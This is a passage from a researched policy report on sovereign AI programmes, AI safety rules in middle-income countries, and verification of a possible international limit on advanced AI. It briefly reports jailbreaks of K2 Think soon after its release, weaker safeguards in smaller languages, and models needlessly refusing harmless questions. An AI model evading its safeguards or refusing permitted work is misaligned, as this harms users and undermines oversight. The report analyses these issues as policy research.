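| Region | Joint or regional effort | Sum | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, 2021–27 | About €7 billion | The EU, member states and companies |
| Africa | Africa AI Fund, proposed in Kigali in April 2025 | $60 billion target | Governments, companies and donors, if they contribute |
| Africa | Data centres with Nvidia chips in five countries | Up to $720 million | Cassava, a private company |
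| Africa | AI for Development, announced in November 2025 | $1 billion | The UAE |
| Latin America | Latam-GPT | About $550,000 | Chile's national AI centre and partners |
| South-East Asia | SEA-LION and related language models | S$70 million (about $52 million) | Singapore |

Europe's sum is a budget, while the $60 billion for Africa is a target that would exceed the income of most African governments. Much of the more definite money for Africa comes from a single company or from Abu Dhabi, which can decide by itself what to build and where. The 55-member African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but this does not itself provide money for chips.

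ASEAN, the South-East Asian association, published a voluntary guide to AI ethics and governance in 2024. It has no large common fund, partly because members pay equal shares of its secretariat's budget, so what the poorest can afford limits the total. SEA-LION serves the region's languages, but Singapore paid for it and controls its development. The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation have endorsed linking members' AI infrastructure, and cooperation on AI applications "on a voluntary basis", according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

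### Why neighbours still bid alone

Countries that would gain from acting together often gain more by breaking ranks. Suppose Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand all want the same data centre. In the earlier bargaining example, a host got 25 when the company had good alternatives and 45 when it had poor ones, and a country without a deal got 10. If the three agree not to undercut one another, and each has an equal chance of being chosen, each can expect

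(45 + 10 + 10) ÷ 3 ≈ 22,

compared with 15 if they compete. But a country that quietly offers the company slightly better terms wins the project for certain and keeps almost 45. Each government knows that the others face the same temptation.

The European Union can punish this kind of undercutting. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in taxes from Apple, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. ASEAN and the African Union have no body with similar powers.

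American export controls also complicate pooling. A licence for advanced chips can depend on where the chips go and who uses them, so a shared machine in Malaysia might need approvals that a national one elsewhere would not. Governments also hesitate to put tax or health records on a machine under a neighbour's laws, and the same worry led many of them to start sovereign AI programmes.

Cooperation is easier when neighbours have different things to offer. Singapore has money and customers but little spare land or power, while the Malaysian state of Johor has land but needs investors. In January 2025 Malaysia and Singapore agreed on a joint special economic zone in Johor. The two countries have since joined different AI groupings, but Malaysia still offers a 5% corporate tax rate for up to 15 years to companies that make certain investments in the zone, including in parts of the AI supply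 chain.

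## Do sovereign AI programmes help or hinder the adoption of safety rules?

Governments that fund AI models and court foreign investors also have to decide what to require of the same companies. Safety rules can require developers to test and secure their systems and report serious failures. Sovereign AI programmes have funded a little safety research, mostly in India, and have given regulators some local companies to supervise. Few governments have placed binding duties on developers of large models, and in some cases the wish to attract or protect AI companies seems to have slowed them down.

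### What a programme can add

A safety institute is a public body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and failures. India set one up under the IndiaAI Mission as a hub that universities and companies join by taking on projects, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. Its job includes researching safety problems "relevant to the developing world" (IndiaAI). By July 2026 the mission was supporting 13 projects (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, 2026). Five of them, described by ETV Bharat, cover topics such as fake voices, forged signatures, gender bias in farming chatbots and tools for finding security holes in language models.

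The mission set aside only ₹20.46 crore (about $2.4 million) for safe and trusted AI, which is 0.2% of its total budget. Sarvam's computing subsidy was nearly five times as large. If the 13 projects shared the whole sum equally, each would get about $180,000. That could pay for a useful tool, but not for a permanent team to test each new model.

A programme can also give a regulator a domestic company to regulate. India cannot inspect the Chinese developer of a model that Indians use over the internet. When Sarvam runs a copy of that model in India, the government can require Sarvam to test it, keep logs and report failures.

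Public money gives the government another way to set conditions. In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would let only approved companies bid for government AI projects, to make sure that departments use AI safely, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The mission could also attach conditions to its subsidised GPU-hours without a new law, by making developers publish safety tests before they receive the last part of their subsidy.

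Foreign chips can come with security conditions, as G42's did. These cover who uses the chips and whether China can access them, but not what a model will help its users do. The US government relaxed some of the conditions in July 2026 for reasons that had little to do with safety.

### What a programme can discourage

India provides an early example of a government backing away from a rule. On 1 March 2024 the IT ministry told online platforms to get its permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to the public. Start-up founders objected, and a minister replied that the rule was meant for large platforms. Two weeks later the ministry dropped the permission requirement. The cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission during those two weeks. The rule deserved much of the criticism because it did not define an under-tested model, but the ministry did not replace it with a clearer testing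 requirement.

The best-known case of governments protecting national champions is from the EU. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France wanted to protect Mistral, which had a former French digital minister as an adviser. The three governments' opposition led to lighter rules, but the final law kept binding duties. It applies the heaviest ones only to the largest models and exempts open models from some of the others.

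India's newest security guidance does not relax its standard for start-ups. CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, published the guidelines for auditing AI systems in November 2026, with four tiers of risk. But according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026), the document does not specify which law it rests on or what happens to a company that ignores it. If nobody enforces the guidelines, the equal standard will place little burden on start-ups.

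Trade deals can also hinder safety rules. A clause that would stop Indonesia and Malaysia from demanding American source code as a condition of doing business might also complicate a rule that let government inspectors examine AI models.

Sovereignty can also make safety rules look like foreign control, particularly when the countries that write them already have the leading companies. But people use the same argument in favour of rules. An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world and "India will inherit their answers". (The existing institute evidently did not satisfy its writer.)

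The American order that cut off access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 seems to have strengthened the case for regulation in India. In December 2025 the Indian government preferred to rely on existing laws. Nadkarni reports that on 9 July 2026, nine days after Washington lifted the order, Krishnan of the IT ministry said the government would start drafting AI rules. Later that month Krishnan pointed out that the United States, once the most vocal opponent of regulation, was now "regulating access to certain frontier models", according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026).

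### Twenty jurisdictions, 85 binding provisions

These examples do not show how common either effect is. The broadest evidence on the rules themselves comes from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). General-purpose AI means models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

The study covers 19 countries and territories, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru, and the European Union. None hosts a developer of frontier models, which the study defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Schwab and colleagues chose them for regional spread and for the languages their team could read. They then scored each one on its economy, defence, computing and resources, diplomacy, institutions and role in international AI governance, to check that the sample ranged from weak to strong.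 The sample leaves out Indonesia, Malaysia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Saudi Arabia.

The team looked for provisions in four areas:

- assessing risks to a whole sector or society,
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them,
- banning particular uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and
- reporting serious incidents.

It is based on the original legal texts up to 30 July 2026 and records an area as empty only after a full search. Researchers used Anthropic's Claude model to propose many of the codings and checked each one. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

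Of the 382 provisions in 101 documents, only 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten of the 20 jurisdictions have none of their own. France and Germany are among the ten because their binding rules come from the EU.

| Jurisdiction | Provisions found | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 44 | 12 |
| UAE | 32 | 2 |
| Japan | 25 | 0 |
| India | 20 | 1 |
| South Korea | 16 | 8 |
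| France and Germany, without EU law | 15 | 0 |

Binding provisions do not always apply to model developers. All 12 of Britain's are in laws on online safety and crime, and Brazil's cover courts, elections and criminal offences. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, require developers to test their models. The paper's abstract says that only the EU has such a duty, but its detailed findings include the Korean one. Most of the 136 let the company or agency assess itself.

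Eleven jurisdictions have a public body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The institutes in India, Britain, Japan and Singapore have no enforcement powers, so they cannot delay an unsafe product, however good their testing is.

Comparing these results with the CNAS spending figures gives a mixed picture. The UAE and Japan, the two biggest spenders, have 57 provisions between them. Only two are binding, both in the UAE, and they apply only in Dubai's international financial centre. The EU and South Korea also spend heavily but have binding rules for developers, while South Africa, which has barely begun a programme, has no rules that met the study's test. Spending does not prevent regulation, but 20 cases are too few to say whether spending delays it.

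Counting laws can also understate the pressure on companies. A Japanese expert told the team that firms there take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and an Emirati bank that ignores its central bank's guidance risks losing its licence. Such pressure affects banks and government suppliers much more than model developers. The study also excludes defence and national security, where some of the strictest rules may be secret.

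### Would the rules even apply to national models?

The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and so owes the heaviest duties, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. South Korea sets the line at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. A common rule of thumb for a language model is

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × training tokens.

For Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, below both thresholds. Sarvam 105B uses only about 10 billion parameters for each token. If it had trained on as much text as Apertus, it would have needed about 9 × 10²³ calculations, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold.

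India could therefore copy the European threshold without placing the heaviest duties on its own developers, because the companies affected would be American and Chinese. This weakens the argument that such rules would crush local start-ups, and suggests that a government's fear of losing foreign investment, or of a dispute with Washington, matters more. However, a threshold based on computing power can miss a smaller model that is dangerous because its developer trained it specifically for hacking or biology.

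### Five countries' laws

The table compares national rules. The Indonesian entry describes the position at the start of 2026.

| Country | AI rules in force | Can anyone make a developer test a large model? | What is pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Voluntary guidelines (2025); binding rules for online platforms | No | A consultation paper on AI regulation |
| Brazil | Binding rules on AI in courts and elections; criminal law | No | A general AI bill and a consumer-rights bill |
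| Indonesia | A 2023 ministerial circular on AI ethics, not binding | No | Presidential regulations on AI ethics and a national roadmap |
| UAE | Ethics principles and central bank guidance; binding data rules in one Dubai free zone | No | None reported |
| Kazakhstan | A general AI law, since January 2026 | Partly: duties depend on a system's use and level of risk | None reported |

**India.** The government's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) combine existing law with voluntary measures, assign technical validation to the safety institute and leave enforcement to sector regulators, such as those for banking or telecoms. The Press Information Bureau (2025) calls them "principle-based and not prescriptive", and according to its later official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), they put innovation ahead of restraint. Some provisions are still demanding, as Schwab and colleagues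 found that the guidelines call for human approval before an AI system takes critical actions on its own. The guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents to which companies could report without fear of a penalty. This might produce more reports than a threat of fines, though companies could also choose not to report.

Sector regulators have begun to add their own rules. The telecoms regulator published draft guidelines on responsible AI on 30 October 2026 (Rai 2026, *TRAI & AI*). A general law would have to bring these rules together. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, argues that such a law should grade systems by risk, as the EU does, and hold the state to the same standard as business. An equal standard matters because the government funds and buys the models and would also regulate them.

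On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days and said industry would have to carry out most of the regulation. By 6 December the ministry had not released the paper, citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024, but it was still before the lower house on 5 November 2026 (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). The bill would ban some uses of AI and require developers to assess and test risky systems and report serious incidents, with a regulator setting the reporting deadline. In June, a lower-house committee approved a narrower bill on consumer rights that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese, *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor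 de IA*, 2026).

Brazil's judicial council has written one of the most complete sets of AI rules in the study. Courts must report harmful events involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the council can order them to correct the fault. The council could act quickly because it already governed the courts.

**The UAE** has many AI principles and few AI laws. Its ethics documents say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people. Emirati documents contain nearly three-quarters of the study's bans aimed at loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer correct or shut down. But the ethics documents are only advice, and the country does not require serious AI incidents to be reported. In June 2026 it created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data with enforcement powers, but the authority has little to enforce until it makes rules.

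**Kazakhstan** shows that a country can build a sovereign AI programme and pass an AI law at the same time. It opened its national supercomputer in July 2025, and in November President Tokayev signed Central Asia's first general AI law. The law bans uses such as manipulating people or scoring their social behaviour, and requires labels on AI-generated material. It also provides for a national AI platform that developers can build on. Like most of the rules in the study, its bans restrict how people use AI systems rather than what a model is able to do.

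### What national developers have published

Sixteen AI companies, two of them Emirati, promised in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. Each framework was to explain which severe risks the company would test for, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to that level.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul? | Frontier safety policy | Safety tests of its models |
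|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam (India) | No | None reported | Describes its safety training; its published benchmarks measure ability |
| BharatGen (India) | No | None reported | None reported |
| Technology Innovation Institute (UAE) | Yes | None by the end of 2025 | None reported for dangerous abilities |
| G42 (UAE) | Yes | Published February 2025 | Scores published for K2 Think, with its university partner |
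| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | No (founded 2025) | None reported | None reported |

G42 published the framework it had promised. The framework lists help with biological weapons and help with offensive hacking as the two dangers to watch for. It sets four levels of precautions for releasing a model and four for protecting it from theft, and the stricter levels apply as a model becomes more capable. A company board oversees the process, so the public has to trust G42 to apply its own rules.

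The K2 Think scores are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.83 for refusing high-risk requests and 0.56 for cybersecurity and data protection, and averaged 0.75 across four areas. The developers deserve credit for publishing the weak score. But within hours of the release in September 2025, outside researchers reported getting past the model's safeguards, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep using that version.

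The Technology Innovation Institute missed the Paris deadline. At the end of 2025, METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, listed 12 companies with published safety policies, and the institute was not among them. Its Falcon models are well behind the frontier, so the practical danger was small. But it had made the same promise as G42, and no authority could make either of them keep it.

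Sarvam trained its models to handle ordinary risks and risks specific to India. It wrote a guide to how the models should behave, partly inspired by those of the leading American companies. It also ran automated attacks on the models to find weak points, then trained them to respond safely. This is standard good practice. The model card of Sarvam 105B reports scores for knowledge, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks, but a hospital or bank choosing a model would also want to know how often it gives harmful answers in Hindi or Tamil.

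A company whose best model is far behind the frontier can reasonably say that it does not need a frontier safety policy. Sarvam could no longer reasonably say this if it builds the trillion-parameter model it plans for coding, cybersecurity and biological molecules, because G42 singled out cybersecurity and biology as dangerous fields. The Indian government is helping to pay for Indian models, so it could ask for a policy before training starts.

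### Safety training in smaller languages

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests using mostly English examples. This training carries over only partly to other languages, and even less to those with little text in the training data. Countries where people speak those languages therefore get weaker protection from the same product.

In 2025 the international network of safety institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Malay and Swahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker than in English, and weakest when users deliberately tried to get round them. Automated graders also made mistakes in several languages, so the testers needed people who spoke those languages. A country's own institute can do this work better than one in London or Washington.

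IndicSafe, a 2026 benchmark, tested ten leading models in 12 South Asian languages on 6,000 prompts about matters such as caste, religion, health and politics. The safety verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Some models answered when they should have refused, and others refused harmless questions in languages they handled less well. Needless refusals are less alarming, but they deny help to the people governments want local AI to serve.

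Local developers seem to do better at building filters, the separate programs that check a model's input and output. In 2026, researchers in South-East Asia released SEA-Guard, a family of filters trained on examples from the region. In the researchers' own tests, it caught more regionally sensitive or harmful content than existing filters, many of which were trained on text machine-translated from English.

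The evidence on whole models is thinner and partly discouraging. Since 2023 several studies have found that fine-tuning a model can weaken its safety training even if the new examples are harmless. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and Chile's Latam-GPT both adapted foreign models, so their developers cannot assume the original safeguards survived. They need to retest the models in the local language and publish the results. Sarvam avoided this problem by training from scratch, but its small team had to build all the safeguards itself.

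### Fraud first, or catastrophe too?

Many officials in middle-income countries say their governments should first deal with the harms their citizens already suffer. Indians lost ₹22,845 crore (about $2.6 billion) to online fraud in 2024, more than a thousand times the IndiaAI Mission's budget for safe and trusted AI. A welfare system that wrongly rejects an applicant, or a chatbot that understands only English, can do serious harm without advanced capabilities. Jobs are also a concern because India earns so much from exporting software and office work. The finance ministry's chapter on AI in the Government of India's *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* argues for basing strategy on the country's own economic realities instead of copying richer countries.

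India also lacks the power to stop OpenAI or DeepSeek from training a dangerous model, but it can stop a bank from using a biased one. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, advises countries without a frontier developer to concentrate on how people use AI. They have largely done so already. Of the 127 bans in the study, 90 prohibit a use of AI and 24 prohibit an ability. Only one covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking.

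The reply is that the two sets of risks are no longer so separate. A model that finds security holes faster than a bank can fix them creates both a fraud risk and a frontier risk. IBM classified 26% of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated in its 2026 survey, according to Nadkarni. Catastrophic risks also cross borders, so a country would suffer from a disaster caused by a model built elsewhere, possibly with fewer hospitals and engineers to cope.

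Middle-income governments could save money by leaving the testing for such risks to the American and British institutes and the companies themselves, and duplicating their most expensive tests would be wasteful. But those institutes do most of their work in English, have no duty to share results with the Indian or Indonesian government, and cannot order a company to fix anything in India. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, so a country that funds open models takes on some of the responsibility for testing them.

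There is a strong case for putting fraud, exclusion and jobs first when a ministry divides a small research budget, but it is a much weaker reason to place no duties on developers. A rule requiring any company that sells a powerful model in India to hand over its test results and report serious incidents would cost the treasury little, and the same reports would help fraud investigators. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can fix gaps like these on their own, without waiting for an international agreement on which AI abilities to prohibit.

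## What do they mean for international agreements on advanced AI?

A government can write its own rules on testing and incident reports, but a limit on the most powerful AI systems would work only if every country able to build them accepted it. Sovereign AI programmes could make such a limit harder to agree by putting chips and skilled teams in more countries. So far they have not changed which countries can build these systems, but a treaty with a low limit would require inspections of many of these programmes.

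### Who would have to agree

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, rich and poor. Epoch estimated these shares mainly from customs records, which works because factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, so most chips cross a border on the way to their buyers (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). The American lead is growing, as the United States received 78% of new capacity in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

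An older dataset based on different evidence gives a similar result. In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters and China had 15%. Its researchers collected public reports on individual clusters, which captured only 10–20% of the world total, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the dataset's figures for China as a lower bound.

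Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of it is abroad, and American companies expect to use about four-fifths of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. If the US government limited what its companies could train, the limit would cover most of that campus even if the UAE had not signed an agreement.

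Countries outside the United States, China and Europe plan to catch up a little in compute. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* estimates that they will reach around 11% of the world total by the end of the decade. Their announced gigawatt-scale projects total almost 24 gigawatts, including 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil. Some of these may never open, as Kenya's stalled data centre suggests.

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), reflects this distribution. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council. States with significant power or special influence over AI development could join the council later, but it is meant to stay small so that it can act quickly.

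How many other countries have to sign depends on where the treaty sets its limit. An H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and might manage 40% of that during training. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so a model at the usual frontier threshold of 10²⁶ calculations would need

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 H100 chips.

The 4,096 chips that India lent to Sarvam would take almost two years to do this. India's whole subsidised pool of more than 45,000 GPUs might do it in a few months if the chips were in one place and equally powerful, but they are spread across sites and vary in power. G42 could do it easily if it gets its gigawatt in Abu Dhabi. An agreement at this level therefore needs the United States, China and perhaps a handful of others.

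The draft treaty, however, bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a total that takes only about 320 H100s three months to reach. Switzerland's Apertus, at roughly 6 × 10²⁴, would have exceeded that limit, and Sarvam 105B would have fallen just under it on the estimate given earlier. Dozens of governments would have to accept inspections, including several that have spent public money on the machines the treaty would restrict.

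### What inspectors would need to know

Anyone can copy a model in minutes and hide it on a hard drive. Chips are much easier to follow because they come from very few factories and use a lot of electricity. Proposals for verifying a limit on AI therefore start by finding out where the large clusters are and then what they are running. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Chipmakers report the serial number and buyer of each advanced chip, and owners declare any cluster above a set size. The draft treaty sets that size at the equivalent of 16 H100s.
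2. A server at a known place sends each chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must come from within 100 × *t* kilometres.
3. Inspectors visit the site and compare the chips with the register. If 1% of the chips in a large hall were missing, a random check of 300 would find at least one gap 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.
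4. Inspectors check what the chips have been doing. In a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023, chips record fingerprints of a model's parameters during training. Inspectors later pick a few stretches at random, obtain the data and repeat the calculations to see whether the results match.

The location check in the second step is inexpensive and hard to spoof. A chip in Johor can respond to a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while one in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, needs at least 45 milliseconds. An owner can delay the response, which makes the chip look further away, but cannot make it arrive sooner. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could respond from somewhere else, so the check depends on tamper-resistant hardware.

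The visits would take more work. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centres were operating or under construction in July 2026, with about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. An inspectorate could manage 60 sites, but the other three-quarters of the world's compute is in smaller ones. Satellites can help find large undeclared sites. A cluster of 32,000 H100s draws around 45 megawatts, but a cluster of 320 draws about half a megawatt and would fit in an ordinary office building.

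Inspectors who check a company's AI training would also see some of its most valuable secrets. Katzke (2025) describes this as a trade-off between transparency and security, but concludes that the United States and China could still cooperate on superintelligence. In the draft treaty, each country would also use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

### When the chips are in a third country

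A country that hosts data centres decides whether inspectors may enter them. A verification system would therefore need the consent of countries such as Malaysia and the UAE even if they never trained a powerful model themselves, because an American or Chinese company could train one there. Hosts might get something in return for their consent, whereas their own models are unlikely to get them much in a negotiation.

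For now, the reports that American export licences can require provide some of the information that a treaty would need. The United States gave up those reports for its approved Emirati buyers in July 2026, but the licences it announced in November for Malaysia, Indonesia, Brazil and others could bring in reports from those countries.

Existing records have large gaps. China's customs service recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets the difference as a sign of smuggling, though customs services can also classify the same goods differently. Epoch's broader estimate is that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025. The ends of that range differ by 1.3 million, enough for about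 forty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ calculations, so a treaty that relied on today's records would start with an uncertainty larger than what it was trying to limit.

Location checks would find chips like these, but they would not detect a Chinese company renting chips in Johor over the internet, because those chips are where their owner says they are. Only records of customers and their work would reveal that, and most hosts do not require them.

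Countries could start tracking chips before they agree on any limits. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that each powerful state wants its rivals to keep track of their own chips, just as the United States wants Russia to keep track of its fissile material, because neither side gains if terrorists or criminals get hold of them. Middle-income countries that host chips would have a similar interest, since none would want a stolen cluster operating on its territory.

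### What governments have backed so far

Middle-income countries have joined three broad efforts on AI governance this year, none of which limits what anyone may build. (Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization do not either.)

| | New Delhi declaration | UN scientific panel | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | February 2026 | Members appointed February 2026 | First met July 2026 |
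| Support | 91 countries and international organisations | 117 votes to 2 in the General Assembly | Delegations from 163 countries attended |
| What it produces | Voluntary principles | Yearly scientific reports | Discussion and a summary by the co-chairs |
| Severe risk | Minor: one of seven pillars covers security and trust | Prominent in its first report | Absent from the four areas of convergence |
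| Access and development | The main theme | Part of its mandate | The main theme |

India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The pillars of the New Delhi Declaration include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science and skills, and its preamble says that AI's promise is best realised when humanity shares the benefits. Signatories include the United States and Britain (ThePrint, 2026, *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration*), which had both refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. The number of endorsements later rose to 91 (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*).

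Earlier summits put more emphasis on frontier risks and safety commitments (The Week, *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). When Britain hosted, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya all signed the Bletchley declaration, which refers to the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also accepted a development agenda when India hosted, so neither text is strong evidence of what they would give up in a treaty.

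The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Dialogue together in August 2025, in a resolution about sustainable development and digital divides (UN). Their remit excludes military AI. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, and they serve for three years in a personal capacity. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the appointments, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. America's European allies voted in favour.

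The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has members from India, South Africa, Pakistan, Egypt, Uganda and the UAE, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines. In July its preliminary report warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities (UN (2026)). It also concluded that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. The first full report is due in 2027. The panel cannot recommend particular policies, but Indian or South African officials may accept its findings more easily than those of a British or American institute.

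**The Global Dialogue** met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, found that views were beginning to converge: AI's promise for development, gaps in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027.

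Researchers from Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment found the same priorities in sovereignty policies. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, their Stanford FSI memo from a June 2026 workshop, reports that dependence, extraction and market concentration dominate debates about sovereignty, while cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI seem remote. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model that month, foreign governments paid more attention to this use of a "kill switch" than to the dangerous abilities that had worried American officials.

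### A bargain like the nuclear one

These priorities suggest a trade in which countries without frontier AI accept limits and inspections, and the leaders share the benefits. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a similar trade. The five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 kept their weapons and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The others agreed not to build any and accepted inspections of their nuclear material, and in return got a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

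In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed an international AI agreement called "Chips for Peace". Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and stop non-members from undercutting them. Stanford FSI raises the possibility of a narrower offer, in which the United States would assure other countries access to frontier AI in exchange for safety and security commitments.

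The comparison holds in some useful ways. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce physical goods that inspectors can count. Few countries make them, and most governments want the civilian uses far more than the dangerous ones. India, Brazil and Indonesia keep asking for access, so the leading AI countries have something to offer them.

The comparison with nuclear agreements fails when inspectors try to tell safe uses from dangerous ones. Power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched to 5% or less, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. Inspecting AI chips doesn't distinguish their uses in the same way, because the same chips can run a hospital's chatbot and train a model for hacking on the same day.

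The main danger, an accident with a superintelligent system, would most likely start with an American or Chinese developer, so a treaty that restrained only the weaker countries would also do little to prevent it. India refused to sign the NPT because it made the inequality between nuclear and non-nuclear states permanent, and would object to such an AI treaty for the same reason. India is far from building a frontier model, so its promise not to build one is worth little to the United States. Its consent to inspections, or to security rules for chips on its soil, might be worth more.

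Sharing the benefits is difficult. A leading country that gives access to a model on its own servers can withdraw that access overnight, as the United States did in June. If it hands over the model's parameters instead, it cannot take them back, and the recipient can adapt them for purposes the treaty forbids. Nuclear suppliers have faced a similar problem. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

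Stanford FSI lists further obstacles to a deal on access. Many governments do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner, and warnings of catastrophe do not persuade countries that are more worried about jobs. The offer would also work best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, while a small African state might get nothing. India's nuclear history supports this. In 2008 supplier countries agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology although it had never joined the NPT, a concession that its size and strategic value made possible.

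### Can middle powers press the United States and China?

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, published by the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that middle powers form a coalition to deter anyone from building superintelligence. The coalition would not need the superpowers' cooperation at first. Its members would start with economic pressure and could go much further if that failed. The paper argues that a country unable to compete in the AI race is otherwise left with a "Vassal's Wager", which means allying with a superpower and hoping it respects the country's sovereignty after it wins. Even a good ally could not protect the country if the superpower lost control of its own AI.

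A rival plan, in Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting…*, aims mostly to secure a share of the technology. Countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment would keep supplying the United States in exchange for access to its best AI. To make their threat to cut off supply credible, they would have to be ready to sell to China instead. Later they might demand kill switches on American data centres, in case the United States broke its promise once it had superintelligence. Forethought, a research group, acknowledges that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

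Both plans depend on countries that can hurt the American AI industry. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan might do this by withholding chips or chipmaking machines. India could offer a coalition a large market, and Brazil could offer minerals, but neither could stop Nvidia's production.

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, argues that trying to steer American or Chinese AI development from outside is a mistake. He gives several reasons:

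- Foreign rules do not hold when they start to hurt. If the EU's AI Act became burdensome, American developers could get their government to retaliate. Such rules work best when few politicians notice them, and everyone now notices AI.
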